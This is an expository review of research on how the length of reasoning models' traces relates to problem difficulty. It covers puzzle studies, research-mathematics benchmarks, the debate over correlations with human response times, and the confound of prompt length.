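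The adjustment leaves a lot of unnecessary text. Under every instruction, GPT-4o wrote less on questions it could answer without reasoning, but its responses to them were still long. If it had used the minimum on each question, it would have needed an average of 121 tokens instead of 586 on MMLU-Pro, and 24 instead of 266 on GSM8K. These savings are upper limits because the calculation assumes that the model knows each threshold in advance, and it counts no tokens for questions that no instruction solved, which a real model would attempt anyway.

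Lee, Che and Peng did not test reasoning models, and their thresholds come from responses that averaged at most a few hundred tokens. Estimating a threshold requires many responses to each question, which takes far more compute when a single trace runs to 10,000 tokens.

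## Trace length from easy to hard problems

Most studies of reasoning models give a model problems of increasing difficulty and record how long its traces are, rather than estimating a minimum length for each question. In these studies, models write far more than they need on the easiest problems, and their traces lengthen as the problems get harder. On problems that a model cannot solve, the traces often stop growing or get shorter.

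### Long traces on trivial problems

Researchers call unnecessary text on easy problems overthinking. The term was in use by December 2024, when a paper on models like o1 put the sum 2+3 in its title. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), looked at where in a trace the unnecessary text appears.

The study used four puzzles whose size the researchers could set. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers extracted every list of moves from the traces of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran each list through a simulator. With one to four disks, correct lists tended to come early in the trace, and accuracy then fell or fluctuated. With five to seven disks, accuracy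 rose slightly towards the end of the trace. With eight or more, almost no list was correct. On easy puzzles, models with reasoning switched off did about as well as those with it on, or better, and used fewer tokens.

The fall in accuracy on small puzzles comes partly from how the researchers counted. They recorded each distinct list only once, where it first appeared. If a model solves the puzzle, repeats the solution three times as a check and then tries one faulty variation, the record contains one correct list followed by one wrong one. The text after the first correct list is still padding, but the record exaggerates how much of it is new mistakes.

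More recent models also write at length when there is nothing to decide. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang et al., 2026) includes a complete game in which gpt-oss-120b draws a path through a small grid while a program lists the legal moves at each step. Only one move was legal at each of the last three of the five steps, but the model still wrote about a hundred words or more each time, working out which coordinate was the row, finding its position and checking the rules. It was probably starting afresh at every step, because at the second step it tried to guess where its own path had begun.

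Rereading the problem adds tokens to a trace even when the problem takes little work to solve. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens rereading the problem and then 20 tokens for each step of work. A one-step problem produces 320 tokens and a 30-step problem produces 900, so thirty times the work produces less than three times the length. On the trivial questions that Nous Research used, where models averaged hundreds of tokens, this fixed part may make up nearly the whole trace. Ratios between the lengths of short traces are therefore a poor measure of ratios of work.

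### Thirty versions of one task

Trace length follows difficulty most closely when the harder problem is a longer version of the easier one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, 2025) wrote 40 seed questions, ten each in mathematics, science, language and code, and made a series of 30 variants from each. Variant N applies the same operation N times. In one series, for example, the operation is an update to a two-by-two matrix. The order of difficulty within a series is therefore known, even if some operations take more work than others.

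The researchers wanted to test what they call the compute law, which describes how an ideal reasoning model would behave:

C(x) = αK(x) + o(K(x)).

Here C(x) is the average trace length on question x, K(x) is the number of elementary steps in the shortest solution, and α is a constant for each model. The last term is overhead that becomes negligible on long problems. Nobody can compute K for most questions, because that would mean ruling out every shorter solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two consequences of the law. A harder question should get a trace at least as long as an easier one, and two unrelated questions asked together should get a trace about as long as their separate traces combined.

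They ran ten open models with 1.5 to 80 billion parameters and sampled eight responses to each question. For each N, they averaged the trace lengths over all 40 series, after rescaling each series so that none dominated, and computed the rank correlation between these averages and N. The correlation was 0.875 for the smallest model, a distilled R1, and between 0.967 and 0.995 for the other nine. The smallest model's correlation also varied widely by subject. It was 0.910 in science, 0.151 in code and −0.346 in language, where its traces tended to get shorter as N increased.

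Each of the 30 points averages 320 responses, which hides most of the scatter. If individual trace lengths correlated with N at only 0.3, with independent scatter, the averages would still correlate at about 0.98. A rank correlation also ignores whether length grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a model that writes 300 tokens plus 20 per step would score a perfect 1. The test therefore supports the claim that traces get longer on average as a given task gets longer, but it doesn't show that length can rank problems from different tasks.

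The models did much worse on the second consequence. Zhang and colleagues took 500 mathematics questions, formed 250 pairs from different subjects, and compared the trace length for each pair with the sum of the lengths for its two questions. They added up the absolute differences and divided by the total of the sums, so a score of zero means that lengths add up exactly. The ten models scored between 0.322 and 0.528.

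A model that wrote the same number of tokens for every prompt, whether it contained one question or two, would score 0.5. All ten models scored closer to 0.5 than to zero, and the smallest did worse than 0.5. Part of each score is random variation, however. With eight samples per prompt, a model that obeyed the rule exactly would still score about 0.17 if the standard deviation of its trace lengths for each prompt were half their mean. The token cap of 20,480 also makes trace lengths less additive, because two questions that take 12,000 tokens each cannot take 24,000 together.

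The headline of The Decoder's report on this study, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, fits one example in the paper but not its main results. In that example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens on a squaring question than on one that combined summing and squaring, and it was 12.5 points less accurate on the squaring question. The Decoder attributes the lower accuracy to the combined question instead. If the researchers drew eight samples here, as they did in the benchmark, the 12.5-point difference is a single response. In the graded series, nearly every model wrote longer traces for the harder variants.

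Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models to follow the rule. They had a 14-billion-parameter model answer each pair and its two questions eight times, kept the correct responses whose lengths came closest to adding up, and used about 3,900 of these examples to train smaller models. The smallest model's score on the pairs improved from 0.528 to 0.314. Its rank correlation on the graded series rose from 0.875 to 0.977 overall and from 0.151 to 0.914 in code, although the training included no graded series. Some of this gain may come from imitating the larger model, whose own correlation was 0.990. Still, a few thousand examples can turn a weak relationship between length and difficulty into a strong one.

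Average accuracy over six sets of mathematics and science problems also improved, from 47.6% to 52.4%. Training on randomly chosen correct responses from the same larger model raised it only to 49.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models which follow their laws reason better. The 3.1-point gap between the two methods could also come from another property of the selected responses, such as their length.

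### Puzzles that outgrow the model

The Apple study became widely known for its results on the hardest problems. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues used a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places, a river crossing, and a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. They tested o3-mini at medium and high effort, DeepSeek-R1, a distilled R1 with 32 billion parameters, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 samples at each puzzle size.

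Traces lengthened and accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, but the traces began to shorten near the size at which accuracy dropped to almost zero. Trace length fell most steeply for o3-mini and least steeply for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most traces were well below the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues call the shortening a scaling limit because the models reduced their "reasoning effort" when the puzzles required more of it.

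Part of the rise comes from the prompt, which required models to list every move of each solution they considered in the trace. At roughly ten tokens per move, a list takes about 300 tokens for five disks and 2,600 for eight. A model that considered two solutions at each size would therefore write a trace more than eight times as long for eight disks as for five, without changing its approach.

Critics objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles did not fit within the output limit. At ten tokens per move, one list of moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. Twelve disks may still be too many. One list takes about 41,000 tokens, and a model that followed the instructions would write it at least twice, in the trace and in the answer.

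The limit cannot explain the collapse in accuracy, though, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where listing the moves takes at most a few thousand tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it usually came within the first 100 of 1,023.

A more serious objection was that some versions of the river crossing puzzle had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The original study used a three-person boat for larger groups, but six or more pairs cannot cross in one. The revised version acknowledges that groups this large need a four-person boat and keeps only the smaller groups. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their finding stands, because accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution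 takes 11 moves.

The unsolvable instances matter more for trace length than for accuracy. A model that recognizes a puzzle as impossible is right to stop early, so shorter traces on these instances would not show a lack of effort. But models don't always stop early. They wrote their longest traces on the impossible version of the bridge puzzle that Nous Research tested.

Other critics blamed the random choice of tokens, which makes at least one error in a long list of moves nearly certain. At 99% accuracy per move, a list of 255 moves would be fully correct only 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tested this explanation by having R1 always choose the most probable token. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi then collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. On the blocks puzzle it collapsed at 4 blocks instead of 30, so random choice had helped there. Random errors were therefore not the main cause,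 but a model can still make errors when its most probable token is wrong.

The number of moves was also a poor predictor of which puzzles the models could solve. They solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, yet failed on river crossings and checker puzzles that needed around ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare in training data, and they compare sizes only within one type of puzzle. Trace lengths should also be compared only within a type, because a trace that is long for one type of puzzle may be short for another.

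### Problems that nobody has solved

Research mathematics extends the difficulty scale to problems that models can't be expected to solve. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani et al., 2026) collects 113 problems whose answers a program can check. The ten solved problems form level 0. The researchers sorted the 103 open problems into three further levels by their own judgement. Level 1 problems look solvable with known techniques, level 2 problems need significant new insights, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough.

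Each model attempted each problem once, at its highest effort setting. The open models had a limit of 128,000 tokens. The table gives the average number of output tokens in failed attempts, in thousands.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
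| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |

For DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini, failed attempts were about 27% to 36% shorter at level 3 than at level 0. Much of that drop happens between levels 0 and 1, but the level 0 averages include only seven to nine failures per model, because that level has ten problems and each model in the table solved one to three of them. Between levels 1 and 3, failed attempts get 10% to 18% shorter for four models and 19% longer for Kimi.

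The table includes only failed attempts, which also makes the fall steeper. At level 0, successful attempts were shorter than failed ones, so leaving them out raises the average. None of the five models solved anything above level 0, so their averages at higher levels are the same either way. Over all attempts, DeepSeek averaged 62,800 tokens at level 0, 63,500 at level 1 and 61,800 at level 2, dropping below this range only at level 3. GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved five problems at level 0 and three at level 1, shows a clearer peak, averaging 34,900 tokens over all attempts at level 0, 51,200 at level 1, 40,900 at level 2 and 26,900 at level 3.

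Wang and colleagues also counted how often the three open models changed strategy, by searching their traces for phrases that typically signal a change. The number of changes per 1,000 tokens rose with every level, from 1.16 to 1.81 for DeepSeek, from 1.04 to 3.00 for GLM and from 1.45 to 3.41 for Kimi. Multiplying these rates by average trace length gives the approximate number of changes per problem, which rose between level 0 and level 3 from 73 to 99 for DeepSeek, from 58 to 178 for GLM and from 86 to 219 for Kimi. DeepSeek's number rose even though its traces were shorter at level 3. The models therefore tried more approaches on harder problems and dropped each one sooner.

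Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models give up on individual approaches more quickly when a problem is hard. In one trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro was looking for a formula for the volume of a knot. After trying several combinations of constants, it wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", and submitted a formula it called a guess. In this and other traces, models also mentioned running out of time, although the prompt set no time limit. A check for loops found them in at most 1% of responses, so repetition explains few of the long traces.

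The levels are a weak measure of difficulty for these models. They reflect the researchers' opinion of how far mathematicians are from a solution, and a model that solves nothing at the three upper levels does equally badly on all of them. The minimum trace length it would need to solve those problems is unknown, and possibly no length is enough. The shape of these curves therefore depends on how models behave when they fail, which varies between models.

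### Puzzles that people find easy

Models can also reach their limits on problems that most people solve within minutes. *SPaRC* (2025) contains grid puzzles that require drawing a path that obeys several rules at once, such as passing through every dot and keeping stones of different colours apart. The difficulty score, from 1 to 5, combines the number of rules, how densely they fill the grid and how they may interact. Six people solved 98 of 100 puzzles by majority vote, with three people per puzzle. The best model, o4-mini, solved 15.8% of 500 puzzles.

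The table compares people's times with the output of two open models. QwQ is a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 is an ordinary language model with 72 billion.

| Difficulty | People's average time (seconds) | QwQ accuracy | QwQ tokens | Qwen 2.5 accuracy | Qwen 2.5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 14,433 | 0.0% | 790 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 5.9% | 14,200 | 1.7% | 888 |
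| 3 | 26.7 | 2.5% | 13,983 | 0.0% | 953 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 1.2% | 14,072 | 0.0% | 1,037 |
| 5 | 131.5 | 0.0% | 13,114 | 0.0% | 1,161 |

In *SPaRC*, people took about 12 times as long on the hardest puzzles as on the easiest (the paper reports up to 13 times), while QwQ's output was 9% shorter on the hardest. *SPaRC* concludes that models do not scale their reasoning with difficulty. However, QwQ failed on four fifths of even the easiest puzzles, so its token counts mostly measure how much it writes before submitting a wrong answer. People's times mostly measure how long it takes to find a solution, because they solved at least 94% of the puzzles at every level.

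Qwen 2.5 shows even more clearly that length can be a poor indicator of success. It solved almost nothing, yet its output grew by 47% from the easiest puzzles to the hardest. Harder puzzles have larger grids and more rules, so a model has more to restate and a longer path to write down. Judged by length alone, Qwen 2.5 would seem to adjust its effort to difficulty far better than QwQ, although QwQ solved more puzzles.

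The result also depends on how the puzzle is presented. Kaesberg and colleagues had eight models solve the same 500 puzzles one move at a time, as people had. The models then used up to five times as many reasoning tokens as when they had to give the whole path at once, and up to ten times as many when they could also undo moves. In this setting, token use did rise with difficulty. The extra tokens did not improve accuracy, which fell to nearly zero at the highest difficulty in every setting.

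Kaesberg and colleagues nonetheless list as a main finding that models fail to scale their effort with difficulty. They base this on path length, which grows with difficulty in correct solutions but barely grows in the models' attempts. The models must therefore have written more per step on harder puzzles. One likely reason is that bigger grids take more tokens to copy out, and gpt-oss-120b copied the grid repeatedly in the game printed in full.

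### What a shorter trace can mean

Token caps flatten the curve of trace length against difficulty, but they can make it fall only if researchers drop the truncated traces. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only samples in the requested format, which included a final list of moves. A trace that hit the limit would have had no such list, so the filter may have removed some of the longest traces at the largest puzzle sizes. This could explain part of the fall at those sizes, but not a fall that begins where the traces were far below the limit.

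If a model learned a typical trace length in training, its traces would be about equally long at every difficulty. QwQ's outputs stayed between 13,000 and 14,500 tokens at every level, which looks like a result of training. Tang and colleagues found that doubling the response window nearly doubled trace length, which supports this idea by showing that typical length depends on training conditions as well as on the problems. A typical length cannot explain a halving like GPT-5.4 Pro's, unless the problems at different levels also differ in kind. Some require a formula and others a large table of numbers.

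The third possibility is that models stop early on problems they cannot solve, possibly because of how they are trained. Under GRPO, a problem that the model fails on every attempt doesn't push trace length in either direction, so the length of its traces on such problems depends on what it learned from other problems. This may explain why Kimi's traces get longer on the hardest problems while Gemini's get shorter.

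If the developer adds a length penalty to the reward, a short wrong answer earns more than a long one. Over many problems it can't solve, the model learns to stop quickly on anything similar. If the developer instead multiplies the reward by a length term, wrong answers get zero at any length and the effect disappears. An added penalty could explain the falls in trace length that researchers see in commercial models, but nobody can check this without knowing how the developers computed their rewards.

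A model may also lose very little by stopping early on a problem it cannot solve. In the Apple study, extra attempts did not help any model solve the largest puzzles, however much computation the researchers allowed. In *SPaRC*, giving o4-mini eight attempts instead of one raised the share of puzzles it solved at least once by 32.5 percentage points on the easiest puzzles, but by only 2.3 points on the hardest. These tests added attempts rather than length, so they cannot rule out that a much longer single trace would succeed. They do suggest that a shorter trace is not necessarily the failure to use available computation that Shojaee and colleagues describe.

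Whatever the cause, a drop in trace length on the hardest problems means that difficulty cannot be inferred from length. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 62,800 tokens on the solved problems of level 0 and 61,800 on the open problems of level 2, but it solved three of the ten problems at level 0 and none at level 2. Judged by token counts alone, the two sets would seem about equally hard.

### Claims that models adapt their length

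Developers such as OpenAI present adjusting trace length to problem difficulty as a feature of their products. This claim is easy to support with misleading data, because a company knows how many tokens each request used but seldom knows how hard the request was.

Suppose an old and a new model each write 1,000 tokens on half of all requests and 10,000 on the other half, with the length set independently at random. An analyst labels the requests on which the new model wrote 1,000 tokens as simple. The old model averaged 5,500 tokens on those requests, so the new one seems to save 82%. The old model also averaged 5,500 on the requests where the new one wrote 10,000, so there the new model seems to use almost twice as many tokens. Neither model adapts to difficulty. Both differences appear because the analyst sorted the requests by the new model's token count, which is the quantity being compared.

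A fair test has to rank requests by something other than token use, as the graded series of Zhang and colleagues do. The researchers did not test closed models, which The Decoder attributes to the cost, but they included two open models trained to control their own reasoning length. Thinkless, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a rank correlation of 0.976 between reasoning length and number of steps, compared with 0.875 for the distilled R1 of the same size. On the paired questions, Thinkless scored 0.339 and the distilled R1 scored 0.528. At 7 billion parameters, the training made hardly any difference. AdaptThink and the distilled R1 had correlations of 0.995 and 0.991, and they scored 0.327 and 0.337 on the pairs.

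## Trace length and human response times

People's response times measure problem difficulty independently of any model, so they can be used to check trace length. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2025) is the best-known comparison. The researchers gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, and R1 wrote longer traces on the problems that took people longer. Critics have since disputed what this correlation means, and later studies have found it strong on some tasks and weak on others.

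### Seven tasks

The study used arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and ARC puzzles. In relational problems, the solver works out what follows from a chain of comparisons, such as whether Ann is taller than Carl if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl. In intuitive problems, the solver reads a short story and makes a judgement about causes. In ARC puzzles, the solver infers a transformation from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

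Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, later reused every task except ARC and list these sizes.

| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 84 in digits, 84 in words | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 144 | 58 |

De Varda and colleagues counted R1's tokens instead of timing it, because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). They also found the pattern in five other open models.

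### Within tasks and across tasks

The paper's two main figures measure different things. The within-task figure, 0.57, is the average of seven correlations, one per task, between R1's trace length and people's average time on each problem.

A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times. If both follow bell curves, the problem with the longer trace also takes people longer in about 69 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Trace length therefore helps predict which of two syllogisms people find harder, but it is often wrong for any given pair.

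The reported range behind this average varies by source. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, which came out before the PNAS version, gives correlations of 0.34 to 0.89. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, from September 2026, cites 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27, which is below that range, for relational reasoning. The lowest value may have changed between the preprint and the published paper. Some of these correlations are also imprecise because the tasks have few items. With 32 syllogisms, a measured correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value from about 0.10 to 0.68.

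For the cross-task figure, the researchers correlated average trace length with average response time across the seven tasks and got 0.97. This is much higher than 0.57, but it is based on only seven points, and a few widely spread averages can easily produce a high correlation.

Suppose six tasks take people between 4 and 6 seconds and take a model between 400 and 600 tokens, and the two rankings are unrelated. If a seventh task takes 50 seconds and 5,000 tokens, the correlation over all seven is above 0.97, even after taking logarithms to reduce the influence of the extreme point. That correlation would show only that one task is much longer than the rest for both people and the model. ARC may be such a task in the real data, since MIT News reports that it took people the most time and models the most tokens, while arithmetic took the least of both.

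Averaging also removes the scatter between problems that lowers the within-task correlation. Even if the seven tasks are treated as a random sample of possible tasks, the 95% interval around 0.97 runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1. Hu and Wang, who left out ARC and tested different models, got a cross-task correlation of 0.89. With six tasks, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.99.

The cross-task result does rule out some possibilities, since a model that wrote its longest traces on two-digit sums would have failed the test. But tasks that take people longer also tend to have more text and more steps, so many other measures might pass it too. The number of words or symbols in the question could well match human response times almost as closely as trace length does. The within-task correlations are better evidence, because problems of one kind resemble each other in most other ways.

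### Three letters and three replies

PNAS published three letters criticizing the study in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue that the correlation need not come from similar processes in people and models. To test this, they varied trace length by running gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at settings from no trace to high effort. Accuracy barely changed on five of them.

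If tokens helped the model the way time helps people, they argue, taking tokens away should have made the answers worse. But the test can detect this effect only on problems where the model needs a trace, and most of these tasks are easy for a large model. It can add two small numbers in a single forward pass, for example. The result therefore doesn't show that traces are useless in general.

gpt-oss-120b could answer some problems equally well without a trace, so its traces on those problems were unnecessary. Their length still correlated with human response times, although people presumably need most of the time they spend on a hard syllogism. This weakens the idea of a shared "cost of thinking", because trace length can follow human difficulty without measuring computation that the answer required.

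Vankov and colleagues also compared 12 sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People were slower on the two-digit sums, while gpt-oss-120b wrote a similar number of tokens for both. Twelve problems are too few to detect a small difference, though the human difference was clear on the same problems. According to Hu and Wang, the critics also pointed to long traces for questions as simple as 2 + 2.

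They hypothesize that developers train reasoning models on data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations, so a model may reproduce those lengths without adjusting its computation to the difficulty of the problem. They cite two earlier cases in which correlations with human data misled researchers. Centaur, a language model that its developers presented as a guide to theories of human cognition, repeated 256 digits perfectly in a memory test, which no ordinary person can do. The predictions in Brain-Score, a ranking of how closely image-recognition networks resemble the brain, depended largely on the backgrounds of the pictures.

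De Varda and colleagues replied in a letter titled *Reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and capture key dimensions of problem complexity*. They compared sums that differ in one respect, such as whether they need a carry, to see whether the model uses more tokens where people take longer. Drawing on this reply, Hu and Wang explain the long trace for 2 + 2 as a floor. Trace length grows with complexity, but even the most trivial question gets a minimum length. People's response times have a floor too, since everyone has to read the question and press a key. A floor doesn't change the order of the traces, so it has little effect on a correlation between trace length and response time.

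In a letter, Hu asks whether traces are "cognitive cost or performative scaffolding". Hu argues that the text of a trace may help by giving the model something to build its next words on, without representing the computation that produces the answer, and draws on maze experiments by Kambhampati's group. De Varda and colleagues reply that a trace need not be faithful for its length to be informative. What people say when psychologists ask them to think aloud is not a transparent record of how they solve a problem either.

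The reply is sound, because a trace's length is a separate matter from whether its steps are true. Someone writing in private shorthand could still fill a whiteboard faster on harder problems. But the reply doesn't explain why an unfaithful trace should get longer when a problem gets harder. The model might need to store interim results, or it might have acquired a habit of writing more on harder problems in training, and the correlation with human response times fits both explanations.

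Dujmović argues in a letter that two systems can behave alike without working alike. Journey times for a bird and a car, for example, would correlate well because both depend on distance, but the correlation would not show how a wing or an engine works. De Varda and colleagues reply that the similarity still needs explaining. They claim it at the rational level, which covers what problem a system faces and how it could best spend limited resources on it, and not at the algorithmic level, which covers the steps the system takes.

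In these terms, people and R1 both use more computation on problems that require more, possibly by different methods. This is a more modest claim than the researchers' conclusion, reported by MIT News, that reasoning models have "a human-like approach to thinking" in at least one important way. In the same article, de Varda and Fedorenko, who led the work, say they don't yet know whether models represent information as the brain does. De Varda adds that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably isn't in words.

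### Changing the effort setting

Hu, who wrote the letter about scaffolding, and Wang then tested whether the match with human times depends on the effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on the six tasks. One hypothesis was that the match would improve with effort, because more computation should reflect difficulty more faithfully. The others were that it would peak at medium effort, with the models reasoning too little at low effort and too much at high effort, or that it would not change.

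The correlation is between the logarithm of trace length and the logarithm of people's average time. Logarithms suit quantities that vary by multiples, but two quantities can have perfectly correlated logarithms without growing in proportion. For example, the correlation would be 1 if a model's trace length doubled each time people's average time quadrupled.

The correlations were positive in every combination of task and setting, from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger. Hu and Wang report that all were significant at the 1% level. A correlation of 0.24 is significant at that level only with roughly 100 problems or more, so the lowest values probably come from the 144 intuitive stories, the only task with that many problems.

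The correlations hardly changed with effort. To compare the settings, Hu and Wang applied Fisher's z, a transformation that makes correlations easier to average. The means were 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 at low, medium and high effort, and the cross-task correlations were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892.

Hu and Wang also calculated Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if effort matters by their probability if it doesn't. The three factors lay between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were a little over twice as probable if effort made no difference. By convention, a factor must be below one third to count as moderate evidence of no effect, and they acknowledge that their result is inconclusive. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, one for each combination of model and task.

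The larger problem is that the effort setting barely changed trace length. On arithmetic, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low effort. Differences on formal logic and relational reasoning were larger, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang wrote in their methods section that a stable match would be uninformative if effort failed to change length, yet they treat the match as a finding. In their view, the setting is a ceiling that the traces rarely reach, and training fixed how the model distributes tokens across problems.

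The traces may have had little room to change. In the experiments by Carlon and colleagues, low-effort runs of the same two models usually finished well before high-effort runs on graduate-level science questions. The effort setting therefore does change length on hard enough problems, and a ceiling is only one possible reason why it didn't here. Hu and Wang also argue that a coincidental correlation would not be expected to survive an intervention. But an intervention that leaves the traces unchanged cannot test whether the correlation is a coincidence.

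Even a strong effect on length might not have changed the correlations. If high effort multiplied every trace by k, then

log(kT) = log k + log T,

so each value would shift by the same amount and the correlation would stay exactly the same. Effort can change the correlation only by lengthening some traces proportionally more than others. A stable correlation is therefore compatible both with a model that ignores the setting and with one that obeys it uniformly.

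### Harder and easier sums

Hu and Wang's better evidence comes from arithmetic. Following the reply to Vankov and colleagues, they compared subtraction with addition, sums with and without a carry, three numbers with two, and two-digit with one-digit numbers. Across two formats, two models and three effort settings, this made 48 comparisons. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of them. The exception was gpt-oss-20b at high effort, which used no more tokens on two-digit numbers than on one-digit numbers when the sums were written in words.

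The 48 comparisons are far from independent. The models always chose the most probable token, and effort hardly changed their arithmetic traces, so the three effort settings nearly repeat the same experiment. Both models also come from one family. But even with only the eight combinations of contrast and format counted, the probability of all eight going in the right direction by chance is 1 in 256, so the direction of the effect is reliable.

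Some of these effects could come from the length of the question. A sum of three numbers has more text than a sum of two, and "twenty-seven" is longer than "seven". Carrying is a cleaner test, because 27 + 15 and 21 + 15 are equally long but only the first needs a carry.

People were significantly slower when a sum written in digits needed a carry (p = 0.007), but not when the sum was written in words (p = 0.26). Across both models together, the effect of a carry on trace length was not significant for digits (p ≈ 0.08) or words (p > 0.23). For gpt-oss-120b alone, it was significant for digits at all three effort settings. Hu and Wang think a fixed habit of wordiness can't easily explain this match with people, and they are probably right that a single template for every sum can't produce it.

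A significant result for one format and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the formats differ, for people or for the model. The claim that larger models match people better is based on only two models. A model's writing habits could also vary with the problem. If it has learned to write out carried digits, its trace gets longer whenever a problem involves carrying, whether or not writing the digit down helps.

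These results reduce the conflict with Vankov and colleagues' findings. Across the two studies, gpt-oss-120b seems to write slightly more for harder sums, but the increase is much smaller than in people's response times.

### What distillation does to the match

Hu and Wang also cite an earlier experiment by Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) on distilled models. The correlation between trace length and human response times averaged 0.64 for the original models, which were trained by reinforcement learning, and 0.34 for the distilled models, although the distilled models still wrote long traces that looked like reasoning. Squaring these figures shows that trace length accounts for about 41% of the variation in response times for the original models and about 12% for the distilled ones.

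Vankov and colleagues suggest that models copy the lengths of their training examples. If copying were enough to produce the match, distilled models should have kept most of it, since they learn from the teacher's traces. Hu and Wang conclude that the match comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error how much reasoning a problem takes.

The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Distilled models are usually much smaller than their teachers, and different problems are hard for a smaller model. It may also fail more often and produce long, unfocused traces when it does. A fair test would compare two models of the same size, one distilled and one trained by reinforcement learning.

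Imitation can also strengthen the link between length and difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small distilled model on responses whose lengths added up across questions, its trace lengths followed the number of steps more closely. The effect may therefore depend on which traces the student copies. Across the experiments, training determined how well length tracked difficulty, and this can differ greatly between two models that write similar-looking traces.

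### The length of the question

Prompt length is the most important confound in all these comparisons. A longer question takes people longer to read, and it gives a model more to restate and more details to go through. Trace length and response time can then rise together even if neither reflects the difficulty of the reasoning.

A partial correlation removes the part of the relationship that a third variable explains. If x is trace length, y is response time and z is prompt length, it is

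r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Suppose prompt length correlates at 0.67 with response time and at 0.5 with trace length. If nothing else connects trace length and response time, they will still correlate at about 0.33, but their partial correlation controlling for prompt length will be zero.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* measured the value of 0.67. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In each of the 160 problems, people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose between two explanations of what happened in between. One story began with Alec working at a Renaissance fair and ended with the performers having to make something seem part of the act. The right explanation was that his phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one was that he jumped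 up in front of everyone.

Prompt length matters so much here because people spent more than half their time reading. The problems averaged 33.5 words, which take about eight seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Each of the 120 participants solved 40 problems in a session that averaged 9.2 minutes, so they spent at most about 14 seconds on each problem.

The study also reduces other confounds. The two explanations differed in length by at most one word, so length couldn't give away the answer. The study excluded careless participants through attention checks and a review of response times. Testing abductive reasoning was also a control, because the form of a syllogism partly reveals how hard it is, and a model could write more for hard forms without working anything out. Everyday stories have no such form, although odd wording or unusual content could still act as a cue.

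The table gives partial correlations between trace length and response time, controlling for prompt length. In the single runs, each model always chose the most probable token. For three models, the study also averaged 10 or 25 runs with random sampling at the developer's recommended temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is.

| Model | Single run | Average of sampled runs |
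|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.55 | |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.30 | |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 | |

All eight correlations are significantly above zero, so trace length carries information about human difficulty beyond the length of the question. Correcting for prompt length may remove too much, because longer stories can be harder partly because they contain more to weigh up. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation that remains after the correction.

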